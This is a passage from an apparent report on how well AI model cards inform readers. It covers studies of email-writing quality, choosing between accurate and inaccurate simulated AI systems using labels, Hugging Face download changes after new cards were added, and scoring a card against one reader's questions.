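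Two of the researchers rated the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used. A vague email that could apply to any AI system scored 1, and a specific one with a clear recommendation and varied arguments scored 5. This resembles the substitution test for specificity, but applied to the reader's writing instead of the developer's.

| Readers | Email rating, report | Email rating, card | Average time, report | Average time, card |
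|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 AI developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s |
| 65 compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s |
| 105 members of the public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |

All three groups wrote better emails in less time with the card. The two documents covered the same topics, so a completeness score would not have shown the difference. Only 58% of the developers and compliance experts preferred the card, so their preferences would have understated it. Some participants thought the card left out too much.

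The ratings don't show that people made better decisions, because either recommendation could earn full marks. The criteria included risks and mitigations, which the card set out side by side, so part of the card's advantage may be that its points were easier to find and repeat. The experiment also had no group without a document. It is good evidence that layout and length affect how well people use information, but it didn't vary how informative the underlying facts were.

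### Choosing between good and bad systems

*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 330 people each made 30 decisions about skin cancer images, loan applications and hotel reviews that might be fake. For each decision, they could choose for themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems, and they earned money for correct answers. One group received no information about the AI systems.

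The researchers designed good systems to be right about 90% of the time and bad ones about 15%. Some people saw only the systems' names, while others also saw an accuracy label. The label was imperfect because about a third of the bad systems had high stated accuracy but were trained on poor data. The table shows how often people who used an AI system picked a bad one.

| Bad systems among the ten | Names only | Accuracy label |
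|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32.1% | 5.5% |
| 6 | 56.6% | 34.6% |
| 9 | 92.2% | 84.5% |

The label helped a lot when three of the ten systems were bad, raising earnings by the equivalent of about 1.2 extra correct answers in ten. The gain was 0.8 when six were bad. With nine bad systems, the label did not clearly improve earnings. In that case, four of the ten systems had a high accuracy label, and three of those four were bad.

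Another group faced nine bad systems but saw a label for data quality as well as accuracy. They picked a bad system only 7.7% of the time. People usually get only 50% to 60% of such decisions right by themselves, and this group could identify the good system with certainty, yet they handed over just 57.7% of their decisions to a system. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence and a wish to stay in control as possible reasons.

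A researcher who recorded only choices might blame the documentation for this reluctance. Adding factual questions would distinguish readers who didn't know which tool was better from those who knew and still didn't use it. The labels were much simpler than a model card. People had passed a quiz on what the labels meant and could see them by moving the mouse over a system, while a buyer reading a model card has to find an accuracy figure and work out whether it applies.

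### Downloads after 42 models got new cards

Liang and colleagues tested real model cards on Hugging Face, but measured downloads rather than readers' understanding. They selected 42 fairly popular models that had no card or a card of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote new cards averaging about 600 words, which took around 40 minutes each. The team uploaded them in two batches in November 2022 and compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after. They also tracked 92 similar models whose cards they did not change.

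| | Change in weekly downloads | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 26 models, new cards in the week of 7 November | +2.2% | −1.5% to +5.9% |
| Comparison models for that batch | +2.4% | +0.5% to +4.4% |
| 16 models, new cards in the week of 14 November | +29.0% | +10.6% to +47.5% |

For the 16 models, the comparison group's downloads didn't change significantly, so the new cards may have attracted users. For the 26, the cards made no visible difference. Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect there, but the holiday fell on 24 November, within three weeks of both uploads, and should have affected the comparison models too. With so few models, a surge of interest in one or two could also explain much of the 29% increase. The researchers call for larger randomised studies.

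Even a reliable increase in downloads would show only that the models got more attention. A longer card may bring in more visitors from search engines or make a model look better maintained. One company's software may also download the same model many times without anyone reading the card. Kadasi and colleagues found that fuller documentation was associated with more downloads but only very weakly with better performance.

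An informative card can reduce downloads by showing some people that the model doesn't suit them. Suppose 100 people visit a model's page, and the model would suit 60 of them. With a vague card, half of each group download it, for a total of 50 downloads, 20 of them by people it doesn't suit. With an informative card, 40 of the 60 download it and nobody else does. Downloads fall by 20%, but ten more people get a model that suits them and 20 avoid one that doesn't.

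### Scores for a named reader

Readers need different things from a card, so a single score may not be able to measure how informative it is. The answers in Hugging Face's *Appendix* to its user study support this. One person wanted cards to be exhaustive, "the more info the better", while another valued conciseness. A third found cards hard to explore with a particular use in mind because they hold information for so many audiences. Users also cared a lot about whether a licence allowed their intended use, which may matter much less to a resident affected by the model.

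The objection rules out a universal score, but not a score for a particular reader and decision. The informative RepairSort card answers 8 of 10 questions for a manager who is considering the tool. A tenant who texted about a leak and heard nothing might have five other questions:

- Does a person read my request?
- How soon?
- Does the tool overlook short messages more often?
- Whom can I complain to?
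- How do I ask for a second look?

The card answers the first three, so it scores 3 out of 5 for the tenant. A hub could publish both results, each labeled with the reader's role, so a developer could see that adding a contact address would help tenants.

A developer choosing the questions would be tempted to pick ones its card already answers, so buyers and affected people should write them, and a hub could keep some secret. Questions also differ in importance. If most of a town's tenants write in Spanish, the manager's decision may depend on the language question alone, and nine correct answers to the others won't make up for getting it wrong. Asking readers to choose between tools avoids having to weight the questions, because the test counts only whether they pick the right tool.
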